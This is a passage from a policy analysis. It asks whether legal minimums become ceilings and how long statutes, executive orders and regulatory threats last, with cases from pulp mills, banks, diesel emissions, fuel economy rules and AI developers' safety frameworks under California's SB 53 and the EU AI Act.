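The law made some of this pressure possible by helping outsiders demand more than the legal minimum. A New Zealand statute let residents challenge a mill's permit, and one mill received 169 submissions. British Columbia published a scorecard of polluters, and managers worried about it more than about inspectors. Campaigners also used legal limits as a benchmark, since a mill that broke the law found it harder to claim that it cared about the environment.

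Mills whose managers were more committed to the environment also polluted less. Kagan and colleagues rated each mill's commitment from interviews before analyzing its pollution figures. The strictness of a mill's permit had no statistically significant relationship with how much it polluted, but nine mills are too few to rule out a relationship.

These figures probably overstate the industry's performance. The mills agreed to take part, and the researchers chose three of them for their good reputations. Regulators also tailored permits to each mill, so a large gap may partly reflect a generous limit. Local pressure works best on things that people can notice, such as smells and steam. Dioxin, a toxic by-product of bleaching with chlorine, became a public issue in British Columbia only after it was found in shellfish in 1988. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan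 and Gunningham, 2009), by the same researchers, is less hopeful about trucking.

The mills also never faced a law that looked final. Managers described regulation as a "tightening noose," and the mills made many of their largest investments in anticipation of new rules. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) argues that influence over regulation does more to make corporate environmentalism profitable than cost savings or green customers do. If that was true of the mills, some of their extra effort depended on the prospect of stricter limits.

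The most ambitious mill's experience fits this pattern. It spent $1 billion on new facilities and stopped using chlorine in the early 1990s. But its paper was cream-colored and more expensive, and customers wouldn't pay extra for it. Mounting losses forced the mill to use some chlorine again, which the law still allowed. This brought it closer to the legal minimum, but it still did more than the law required and remained one of the cleanest mills in the study.

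An early minimum can also tie an industry to old equipment. US mills had to install a second stage of wastewater treatment in the 1970s. British Columbia didn't require this of its coastal mills until the 1990s, so by 1998 their equipment was newer and their discharges were lower on average. (The Canadian mills had also polluted much more for the two decades in between.)

### Banks and the fear of falling short

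Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank's core capital must be at least 4.5% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more, and a bank with less than 7% must limit its dividends and bonuses. Supervisors add requirements for the largest banks. At the end of 2024, JPMorgan Chase had 15.7%, above its requirement of about 12.3%.

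Most banks hold more capital than required because if they fall short, supervisors may step in, shareholders lose their dividends, and other lenders may panic. Suppose a bank's capital ratio typically moves up or down by one percentage point in a year, and the requirement is 7%. To keep its chance of ending the year below the requirement to about 1 in 100, the bank has to aim for 9.3%. If officials raise the requirement to 9%, it has to aim for 11.3%, even though it already met the new requirement.

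British banks behaved much like this. Supervisors set a separate capital requirement for each bank and changed it from time to time. Bridges and colleagues (2014), in the Bank of England working paper *The impact of capital requirements on bank lending*, found that after an increase, banks gradually rebuilt their original margin above the minimum. The higher minimum therefore led even banks already above it to raise their capital ratios, though they lent less while they adjusted. Banks also keep a margin for reasons other than regulation. Gropp and Heider (2010), in *The Determinants of Bank Capital Structure*, found that capital rules were of secondary importance in determining the capital structure of large American and European banks between 1991 and 2004.

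The margin above the minimum can also shrink when regulators relax the rules. In June 2007 the FSA let Northern Rock calculate its capital needs with its own risk models, which gave the bank a capital surplus on paper. In July, two months before the run on its branches, the bank announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend.

Banks may be reluctant to use their margin in a crisis, even though that is when it is meant to be used. The economist Charles Goodhart compares them to the only taxi driver at a station late at night, who refuses a traveler because the rules require one taxi to be there at all times. In March 2020, supervisors told banks they could draw on part of their required capital to keep lending during the pandemic, but few did. A 2021 review by the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, found signs that banks with less room above their requirements lent less.

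A large margin above the minimum also shows safety only if the rule measures the risk accurately. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, reported core capital of about 12% at the end of 2022, well above the 7% it needed. The rules let it leave out of that figure about $15 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it planned to keep, which was more than all its core capital.

### Diesel engines tuned to the test

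The best evidence of companies stopping at a requirement comes from diesel cars. The European limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, fell from 500 milligrams per kilometer in 2000 to 80 in 2014. Officials measured compliance in a laboratory, on a fixed driving cycle and at mild temperatures. In *Real-world exhaust emissions from modern diesel cars* (2014), the International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that emissions on the road had fallen by only about 40%, compared with 84% for the limit. The newest cars it studied emitted, on average, about seven times the limit.

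Volkswagen went furthest, by using software that detected emissions tests. On the road, some of its US cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Seven makers of truck engines had already settled similar US charges in 1998.

Other carmakers tuned their cars to the test less blatantly. German officials tested 53 models after the scandal and found that several reduced their exhaust cleaning when the weather was colder than the laboratory. The carmakers argued that a legal exception for protecting the engine allowed this, and in 2016 they agreed to recall 630,000 cars. The cars already had equipment that could have cleaned the exhaust better on the road, so the companies were doing less than they easily could have.

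From September 2017, new models also had to pass a test on public roads, where the weather, traffic and hills vary. The German Environment Agency's estimates suggest that typical road emissions fell from around 500 milligrams per kilometer for the previous generation of cars to around 50, well below the road test's initial limit of 168. Carmakers could no longer predict the exact test conditions, so they needed a margin of safety, as banks and pulp mills do.

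### Which laws invite a ceiling

Of the four ways a minimum can become a ceiling, the best evidence is for managers stopping once they comply. This happens mainly when companies can predict exactly what will count as compliance and outsiders can't see whether they do more. The stall in European carmakers' carbon dioxide cuts after 2015 is another example.

This is a problem for AI laws that mainly require documents. A developer knows for certain whether it has published a safety framework, so it doesn't need to aim above the minimum, and it can rewrite a framework that proves inconvenient. A performance standard would give the developer a reason to aim higher if outside testers used methods it hadn't seen. Suppose a model has to withstand their attacks for 100 hours, and results typically vary by 20 hours from one team to the next. A developer that wants to be 99% sure of passing would have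 to aim for about 147 hours.

Legislators have more direct control over the two legal ways a minimum can become a maximum. They can leave out clauses that override stricter rules or make compliance a defense in court, though Geier's case shows that judges may still read such a defense into a law. Nobody seems to have measured how much these clauses reduce companies' safety efforts.

Companies may do less on safety once a law passes because they no longer have a reason to forestall it. This effect has the least evidence behind it, but it could easily happen in AI. The state laws mostly mirror existing practice, so the most careful developers could cut back a long way and still comply. They have less reason to cut back if they expect legislators to raise the minimum again.

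## Which last longer: statutes, executive orders or threats?

Legislators can lower a minimum as well as raise it, and a new government can stop enforcing it. The text of a statute usually outlasts the politicians who passed it. People who favor binding rules usually cite this as an advantage over threats, which they say end when the politicians behind them lose power. But politicians have found several easy ways to make a statute ineffective without repealing it, and duties that haven't started yet are especially easy to remove.

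### What it takes to undo each kind of rule

A US president can revoke an earlier executive order by issuing a new one, as Thrower points out in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, and doesn't need anyone else's agreement to do so.

An agency rule takes longer to undo because the agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, answer the important ones and issue a final rule with its reasons. Opponents can then challenge the change in court. According to Hopkins (2026), the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* that agencies may change policy but must give a reasoned explanation, particularly when people have come to rely on the old one.

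Undoing a statute takes another statute. Both houses of Congress have to pass it and the president has to sign it, unless two-thirds of each house override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but a simple majority is enough for certain budget bills and for resolutions under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent agency rules. In 2025 Congress used both exceptions against car rules.

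### How often presidents revoke orders

Presidents leave most of their predecessors' orders in place. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) examined the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) extended the data to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders. It found that, leaving out ceremonial orders, 74% had never been revoked. An order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next term.

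Orders lasted longer when they had support beyond the White House. Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, a set of student notes on Thrower's article, reports that the risk of revocation was 20% lower for orders signed under divided government and 30% lower for those based on a recent statute. Thrower attributes the first result to presidents writing more moderate orders when they face a hostile Congress.

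These figures make orders look more durable than they are, because a president can also remove an order's main requirements by amending it. According to *Between Two Fires*, a later study of the same subject, presidents altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some overlap.

Many revocations of executive orders have little to do with politics. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, most of them obsolete. Most revoked orders were revoked by a president of the same party as the one who signed them. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* reports that presidents reversed an average of 7.8% of orders a year after a change of party and 7.1% without one.

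These averages include many routine orders that no successor would bother to revoke. In Lowande and Poznansky's model, which adjusts for other differences, a new president from the other party adds about 4.5 percentage points to the 11% risk. A prominent order on a disputed subject probably faces a much higher risk than that. Revocations after a change of party have also become faster. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, and Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda with a single order, according to Ballotpedia's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

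Lowande and Poznansky also examined orders that move or commit government property or staff, for example by selling land, declassifying documents or creating an office. Presidents revoked 21% of these, compared with 30% of other orders. A successor gains less by revoking an order whose results are hard to reverse. Biden paused construction of Trump's border wall, but the finished sections are still standing. Since the Reagan years, though, only about one order in five has been of this type. Most modern orders start a process or change a procedure, so they work only as long as someone keeps following them.

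### Later Congresses and the laws they inherit

Congress also changes programs that earlier Congresses created. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes how Christopher Berry and William Howell tracked all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003. They found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, which rose when control of Congress changed parties. In a 2010 article with Barry Burden, they found that a program was safest when the parties' strength in Congress was close to what it had been when the program began.

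Most of these programs spend public money, so Congress can end one by not funding it. A law that requires AI developers to test their models needs no yearly funding to remain law, but the regulator that enforces it does. A hostile legislature can therefore cut the regulator's staff without repealing the law.

Even a famous statute can lose important parts. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, survived repeated attempts at repeal, but Congress or the courts removed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they took effect (Scheffler 2024). For example, a tax on expensive health plans was due to start in 2018, but Congress postponed it twice and repealed it in 2019 before anyone had paid it. Scheffler traces such losses partly to compromises that helped pass the law but made it easier to dismantle. Postponing an unpopular duty is a typical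 compromise, because it wins votes now and gives opponents several years to cancel it.

### The bank rules before Silicon Valley Bank failed

Congress can also keep a rule but apply it to fewer companies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve and other regulators relaxed their rules for those banks. Some of the changes went further than the new law required, according to bankregblog's *The Upcoming Congressional Hearings on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*.

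Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and failed the following March. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) calculated what the bank's financial position would have been if the earlier rules had still applied.

| | Under the relaxed rules | Under the earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Core capital, end of 2022 | 12.1% | 10.4% |
| Liquid assets as a share of the requirement, February 2023 | 102.5% | 82.6% |
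| First stress test by supervisors | 2024 | 2020 |

(Liquid assets are those a bank can quickly turn into cash. The relaxed liquidity requirement would not have applied to this bank until late 2023, so in practice it faced no such requirement when it failed.)

To meet the earlier liquidity rule, the bank would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets in February 2023. That might not have saved it, since depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March alone. Under the earlier capital rule, the bank would have had to count $1.9 billion of losses on bonds it might sell, but not the much larger losses on bonds it planned to keep. The review itself says that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", as quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The review lists the looser rules and a less assertive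 style of supervision last among four causes, after the bank's management and two failings by supervisors. The bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed, three times the average for similar banks.

The lost stress tests may have mattered more than the lost capital. Supervisors would have tested the bank every year from 2020, and the bank would have had to test itself twice a year, so someone might have faced the problem in time to fix it. The bank might still have avoided some of the earlier rules by keeping its foreign exposure below $10 billion, since several of them applied to a bank of its size only at or above that level.

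Frontier AI laws depend on thresholds too. Bommasani and colleagues sensibly want officials to be able to adjust these thresholds as the technology changes, but the same power would let a friendlier official exempt a developer without repealing the law.

### A fuel economy law with no fines

Congress left US fuel economy standards in place but removed the penalty for missing them. For years, a carmaker whose fleet fell short had owed $5.50 per car for every 0.1 mile per gallon of the shortfall. Some carmakers preferred to pay because their less efficient vehicles were so profitable. In 2016 the Obama administration raised the rate to $14. A company that sold a million cars and missed the standard by 3 miles per gallon would have owed $165 million at the old rate and $420 million at the new one.

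The first Trump administration tried to stop the penalty increase through the agency that sets the fuel economy standards. A federal appeals court threw out the administration's indefinite delay in 2018 and, in 2020, its attempt to keep the old rate, according to *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties* (2025), a tracker by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The Biden administration then restored the higher rate.

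In July 2025 Congress used a budget bill to reduce the maximum penalty for missing fuel economy standards to zero. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50 on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties for Passenger Cars* notes that the statute and its regulations otherwise remain in force. Carmakers still have a legal duty to meet the standards, but they face no fine if they don't. The budget procedure that let the bill pass by a simple majority covers only provisions that affect government revenue or spending, so it was much easier to remove the fines this way than the standards.

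Regulators told carmakers that they would owe no fuel economy fines going back to the 2022 model year, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025). Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, had paid $190.7 million in fines the year before. A company that had missed the standards since 2022 and not yet paid therefore did better than one that had spent money to meet them. Carmakers will have some reason to wait and see if the next demanding standard lasts.

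The courts had twice protected this penalty from the agency, but Congress still set it to zero. Legislators can do the same to any minimum rule enforced only by fines. If a law also requires companies to get approval before selling a product, as the Clean Air Act does for cars, legislators can't cancel its effect just by changing the fine.

### California's waivers and the endangerment finding

Each set of California's stricter car standards needs a waiver from the EPA. In December 2024 the agency granted one for the state's second electric car mandate, which would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. On 22 May 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 44 to cancel the waiver, and Trump signed the resolution on 12 June, along with two others on trucks.

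Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel California's waivers, even though the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the act didn't apply to waivers. The act bars an agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" as a canceled one, so a future president can't easily restore the waivers. California and ten other states sued the same day. The provision of the Clean Air Act that lets California ask for waivers never changed.

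The EPA's climate rules for cars depended on its 2009 endangerment finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health or welfare. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the finding was the legal foundation for most federal climate regulation. On 12 February 2026 the agency rescinded it and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, again without any change to the statute.

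This took the administration almost 13 months from inauguration day, and the outcome is still in doubt. The repeal took effect on 20 April, while states, environmental groups and industry groups were asking a federal appeals court to make the agency start again (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). Twenty-four states had sued in March. They and others have also asked the EPA to reconsider because it relied on technical analyses it made after public comment closed, Harvard EELP reports. The cases were unresolved on 3 November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*).

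If the EPA wins, the effect could outlast the administration. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) examines the agency's arguments and their consequences for this administration and later ones. If a court holds only that the agency gave good enough reasons, a later president could reverse the decision with better ones. But if it holds that the Clean Air Act never gave the agency the power to regulate greenhouse gases, only Congress could restore the rules. The Supreme Court recognized that power 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), and *From Massachusetts to Major Questions* points out that none of the five justices in the majority is still on the Court.

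In June 2026 the same appeals court refused the new administration's request to throw out a Biden-era limit on soot, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*. Going through the full procedure protects a rule, but it may only delay repeal by a year or two and give the rule a chance of surviving in court.

### What carmakers did with their factories

Carmakers changed their plans quickly. Five days after the Senate voted on California's waiver, GM said it would spend $888 million to build V8 engines at a plant near Buffalo, New York, where it had planned to make parts for electric cars. In June it said that a Michigan factory it had been converting to build electric trucks would build gasoline vehicles instead. In December 2025 Ford announced about $19.5 billion in charges, largely because it was canceling electric models and writing down what it had spent on them.

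Slower electric car sales than the companies expected also contributed to these decisions, as did the end of the federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers on 30 September 2025. The decisions still count against the idea that companies will stay on a new course once they have invested in it. Ford switched a battery factory in Kentucky to making batteries for the power grid, so the investment outlasted the rule but no longer served the rule's purpose.

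Carmakers kept installing catalytic converters through years of postponed deadlines, but the interim standards still required most cars to have one. Drivers also barely noticed the converters, so a company had little to gain from dropping them.

### Two executive orders on AI

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports regular, but it hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order had lasted less than 15 months. If the department had finished the rule, the new administration would have had to go through a formal procedure to repeal it.

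Parts of the order survived in other forms. Days after Biden signed it, the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration kept the office, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and was using it in 2026 to evaluate developers' models before release. That fits Lowande and Poznansky's finding about orders that commit staff and property. California's bills also used the order's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, including SB 53, a state law that a president can't revoke.

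Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws can't preempt those laws by itself, because preemption generally requires an act of Congress, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The order can direct federal lawyers to sue states, but a state law stays in force unless a court rules against it.

Trump's order is therefore also a threat, aimed at legislatures instead of companies. It didn't stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act eight days later or Illinois from passing its own law the following summer. New York's amendments in March 2026 brought its law closer to California's. The order may have contributed to that, although the companies had also been lobbying for changes. The next president can revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

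### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Union amended its AI Act before much of it had taken effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Its main change to the AI Act was to delay the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit.

| Duty | Original date | After the Digital Omnibus |
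|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |

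The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. This was true, and it shows how a law that relies on later documents can slip even when nobody attacks its purpose. Companies respond to the prospect of a weaker law just as they do to the prospect of a stricter one, so a company preparing for August 2026 had good reason to slow down as soon as the Commission published its proposal, months before lawmakers had agreed to anything.

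The duties that matter most for frontier developers were untouched. They were already in force, and the companies had set up staff and procedures to meet them. The policy analyst Anton Leicht is more pessimistic. He argues that the act has faltered after repeated delays and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile (cited in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The Commission did begin using its new powers in August 2026, when it requested information from providers, but it will face more political pressure when it first tries to fine an American company.

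In the United States, duties that start late are the most exposed to a similar delay. Illinois will not require outside audits until January 2028, so opponents have more than a year to argue that auditors aren't ready. California's reporting duties have applied since the start of 2026, so removing them would end reports the state already receives.

### How long a threat lasts

A regulatory threat can end without a repeal. A bill dies when a governor vetoes it, a committee ignores it or the legislature's term runs out. Every AI bill now before Congress will lapse in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to start again, though in a Congress that the November elections made friendlier to them.

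| What ended | Type | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed cap on credit card rates | Threat | 5 months | Congress lost interest |
| SB 1047 | Threat | Under 8 months | A veto |
| Biden's AI order | Executive order | Under 15 months | A new president's signature |
| Stricter standards for banks with $50–250 billion | Statute | Nearly 8 years | A new statute |
| Endangerment finding | Agency finding | 16 years | An agency decision, now in court |
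| Fines for missing fuel economy standards | Statute | About 50 years | A budget bill |

These cases all ended, so they can't show how often each kind of rule ends. But they suggest that the binding rules lasted years longer than the rest. Some threats last longer than the ones in the table. The proposed federal rules that Chang and colleagues studied were pending for an average of 29 months, about twice as long as Biden's AI order was in force.

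Regulatory threats can also return after a bill is defeated. California's legislature passed SB 53 less than a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. A developer that cut its safety budget after the veto would have had little time to benefit from the savings.

An accident can revive a threat much faster. Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michael Barr, called for a broad review of the rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023). That July, regulators proposed that these banks count losses on bonds they might sell, as the earlier rules would have required of Silicon Valley Bank. Banks campaigned hard against the wider package, and regulators still hadn't adopted it 18 months after proposing it, when Trump took office in January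 2025.

People who rely on threats therefore depend on events they can't schedule and would prefer to avoid. A small accident that frightens legislators could do a lot of good, but in AI the first serious accident might be a very large one. Voluntary pledges don't reliably keep companies careful between scares, because a developer can rewrite its own. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

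### Spending that is hard to reverse

A short-lived threat or rule can still have a lasting effect if it leads a company to build something. Suppose a developer can meet a testing requirement either by hiring outside testers for $12 million a year or by building its own laboratory for $40 million and running it for $3 million a year.

If the developer expects the requirement to last two years, the testers will cost $24 million and the laboratory $46 million, so it hires the testers. If it expects eight years, the testers will cost $96 million and the laboratory $64 million, so it builds the laboratory. The laboratory is cheaper if the requirement lasts more than about four and a half years.

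Then suppose the requirement disappears, and testing is worth $5 million a year to the developer for its own reasons, such as avoiding embarrassing failures. A developer with a laboratory will keep testing, because the laboratory costs only $3 million a year to run, while one that hired testers will let them go. How long companies expect a rule to last can therefore affect what they do after it ends, which favors statutes over threats, especially threats that depend on one election.

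This argument is weaker for AI because most AI safety work resembles hiring testers. It uses staff time and computing power, which developers can move to other projects within weeks. Security is a partial exception, because a company that has designed its data centers to protect model weights from theft won't save much by undoing the work.

Rules can also outlast the officials who made them by creating a group that wants to keep them. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model to argue that even an executive order can shift policy permanently if it strengthens the people who benefit and reduces opposition before the next president takes office. Compulsory AI audits would create firms that depend on them for income and would lobby to keep them. Until Illinois's audits begin in 2028, such firms will have much less business to defend.

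## What AI developers changed before and after the first frontier AI laws

Developers began rewriting their safety frameworks before the first of the new AI laws took effect. Because these frameworks are public and dated, outsiders can compare what companies promised while regulation was mostly a threat, what they changed as legal deadlines neared, and what they have done since California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

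### What the laws require

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to a law firm's guide, Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53*, a large developer must:

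- publish a frontier AI framework
- publish a report on each new model before releasing it
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally

It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The first duty in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a developer that breaks the promises in its framework breaks the law. But the framework only has to describe how the developer approaches topics such as thresholds for dangerous abilities. The developer decides where to set those thresholds and how precisely to describe them.

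New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern with a few stricter terms. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits starting in 2028. CSIS notes that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also center on published frameworks.

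The EU AI Act sets its threshold for the most advanced models at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. Signatories with the most advanced models must write a framework, review it at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

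### Promises made before the laws

Much of the evidence on what changed comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version that could be found of twelve developers' frameworks. Only three of the twelve had published one before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind four days before the summit.

In Seoul, companies promised governments they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris the following February. They also promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

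Seven of the twelve developers published their first framework between 3 and 17 February 2025, just before or after the Paris summit. By then Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, so the threat of US regulation was weaker than at the time of the Seoul summit. Most of these companies seem to have been meeting a deadline that they and their competitors had publicly accepted. The EU AI Act may also have encouraged them, since it was already law and its duties for general-purpose models were due to start that August.

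*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that made the Seoul commitments but still had no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The six faced no penalty. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the commitments.

The threat of a California law specifically on frameworks was also brief. SB 53 became a transparency bill only on 9 July 2025, when Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and Newsom signed it less than three months later.

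### What changed in each revision

Seven of the twelve developers have published at least one revised version. Zhu split twelve of these revisions into individual commitments, counted the new ones and recorded whether each existing one became weaker or stronger, disappeared, moved to another document or stayed the same. The cells below give the number of commitments the developer weakened, removed or moved, then the number it strengthened, then the number it added.

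| Developer | Before July 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47 / 10 / 22 | – | 56 / 4 / 26 |
| OpenAI | 30 / 2 / 10 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | – | 17 / 7 / 8 | 6 / 10 / 11 |
| xAI | 1 / 0 / 0 | 18 / 13 / 12 | 24 / 10 / 10 |
| Meta | – | – | 11 / 13 / 57 |
| Microsoft | – | – | 9 / 4 / 8 |
| Naver | – | – | 11 / 4 / 9 |
| **Total** | **78 / 12 / 32** | **35 / 20 / 20** | **117 / 45 / 121** |

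(A dash means that Zhu traced no revision from that period. The count leaves out some revisions, including DeepMind's second version of February 2025 and several of Anthropic's smaller updates.)

When companies changed an existing commitment, they usually weakened it. They did so in 78% of such changes before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards, so they were already weakening commitments well before any frontier AI law bound them.

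New commitments make the recent record look better. Before July 2025, developers weakened 78 commitments and strengthened or added 44. Since January 2026, they have weakened 117 and strengthened or added 166. But Meta accounts for 70 of those 166, and the other developers weakened more commitments (106) than they strengthened or added (96).

These totals give every change the same weight, so adding a paragraph on how a company defines a threat can offset dropping a promise to halt training. Zhu also counts a commitment as weaker if it weakened in one respect and strengthened in another. Anthropic's Claude models did most of the initial sorting. Zhu then reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person checked the results independently. Repeated runs agreed closely on the direction of each change.

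xAI's revision of 30 December 2025 looks most like a response to the law. It appeared two days before SB 53 took effect, and its new title, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, closely follows the statute's own term. It also strengthened three commitments and weakened only one. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework eleven days earlier, partly in language that closely tracks the statute.

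### Revisions that companies didn't explain

SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but not a list of what changed. Zhu compared eight revisions with the company's own account of each, such as a changelog or blog post. For 64% of the material changes, someone who read only the account would not have learned what changed or in which direction. For about half of those, the account named the general topic but not the change itself.

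The share was 60% for revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for those after it. The groups contain only three and five revisions, so the increase isn't evidence that the law made companies more secretive, but the law hasn't obviously made them more open either. Companies left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a new file under the same version number. The new text no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones, so only models that exceeded them were in scope. Anthropic has done better than the others by publishing marked-up copies of most of its revisions, but not of its largest, in February 2026.

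### How good the frameworks are

A framework can improve a lot and still be poor. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it meets in full. Saying that a company "may" do something earns a lower score than saying that it will.

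The median score was 18%, and the lowest was Cohere's 8%. The researchers note that the benchmark is aspirational and that the older industries had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close many of the gaps without new research. Every framework scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept, and nine scored zero for looking for unidentified kinds of risk.

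The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and company surveys up to 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Overall score out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | 2.66 |
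| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | C− | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |

The two studies use different methods and mostly assess different versions of the frameworks, so the columns don't measure progress. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for the version it replaced in February 2026.

According to the index, all five developers in the table published fuller frameworks as US and European deadlines approached. DeepMind's now covers manipulation, models that pursue unintended goals, and risks from models used inside the company. Meta's framework explains in more detail how the company identifies threats. These changes are the best evidence that the laws had some effect on what companies wrote, though the frameworks still often lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker.

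Overall grades changed little from the previous edition, in winter 2025. Meta rose from D to D+, xAI fell from D to F, and Anthropic and DeepMind stayed the same. OpenAI either stayed at C+ or fell to C, as the report gives both grades. The grades of two of the three Chinese companies in the index also fell, so some of the declines may reflect stricter grading.

The frameworks gained a lot of detail, but the reviewers' sharpest criticism was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. These were probably the most expensive promises in the frameworks, because a company that kept one could lose months of sales to its rivals. None of the new laws requires a developer to make such a promise.

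### How a law can reward vague promises

Binding a company to its own framework gives it an incentive to make vaguer promises. Suppose a developer promises that outside experts will spend two weeks testing every model before release. It releases ten models a year and expects to cut one test short in the rush to match a rival. When the promise was voluntary, breaking it would have been embarrassing. Under SB 53, breaking it could also bring a $1 million fine. The developer can avoid the fine by rewriting the promise to say that experts "may" test models "where appropriate", whether or not it does any less testing.

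The fine is small for companies of this size, equal to 0.2% of annual sales for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. But vague wording costs even less and also protects the company from bad publicity and awkward questions from regulators.

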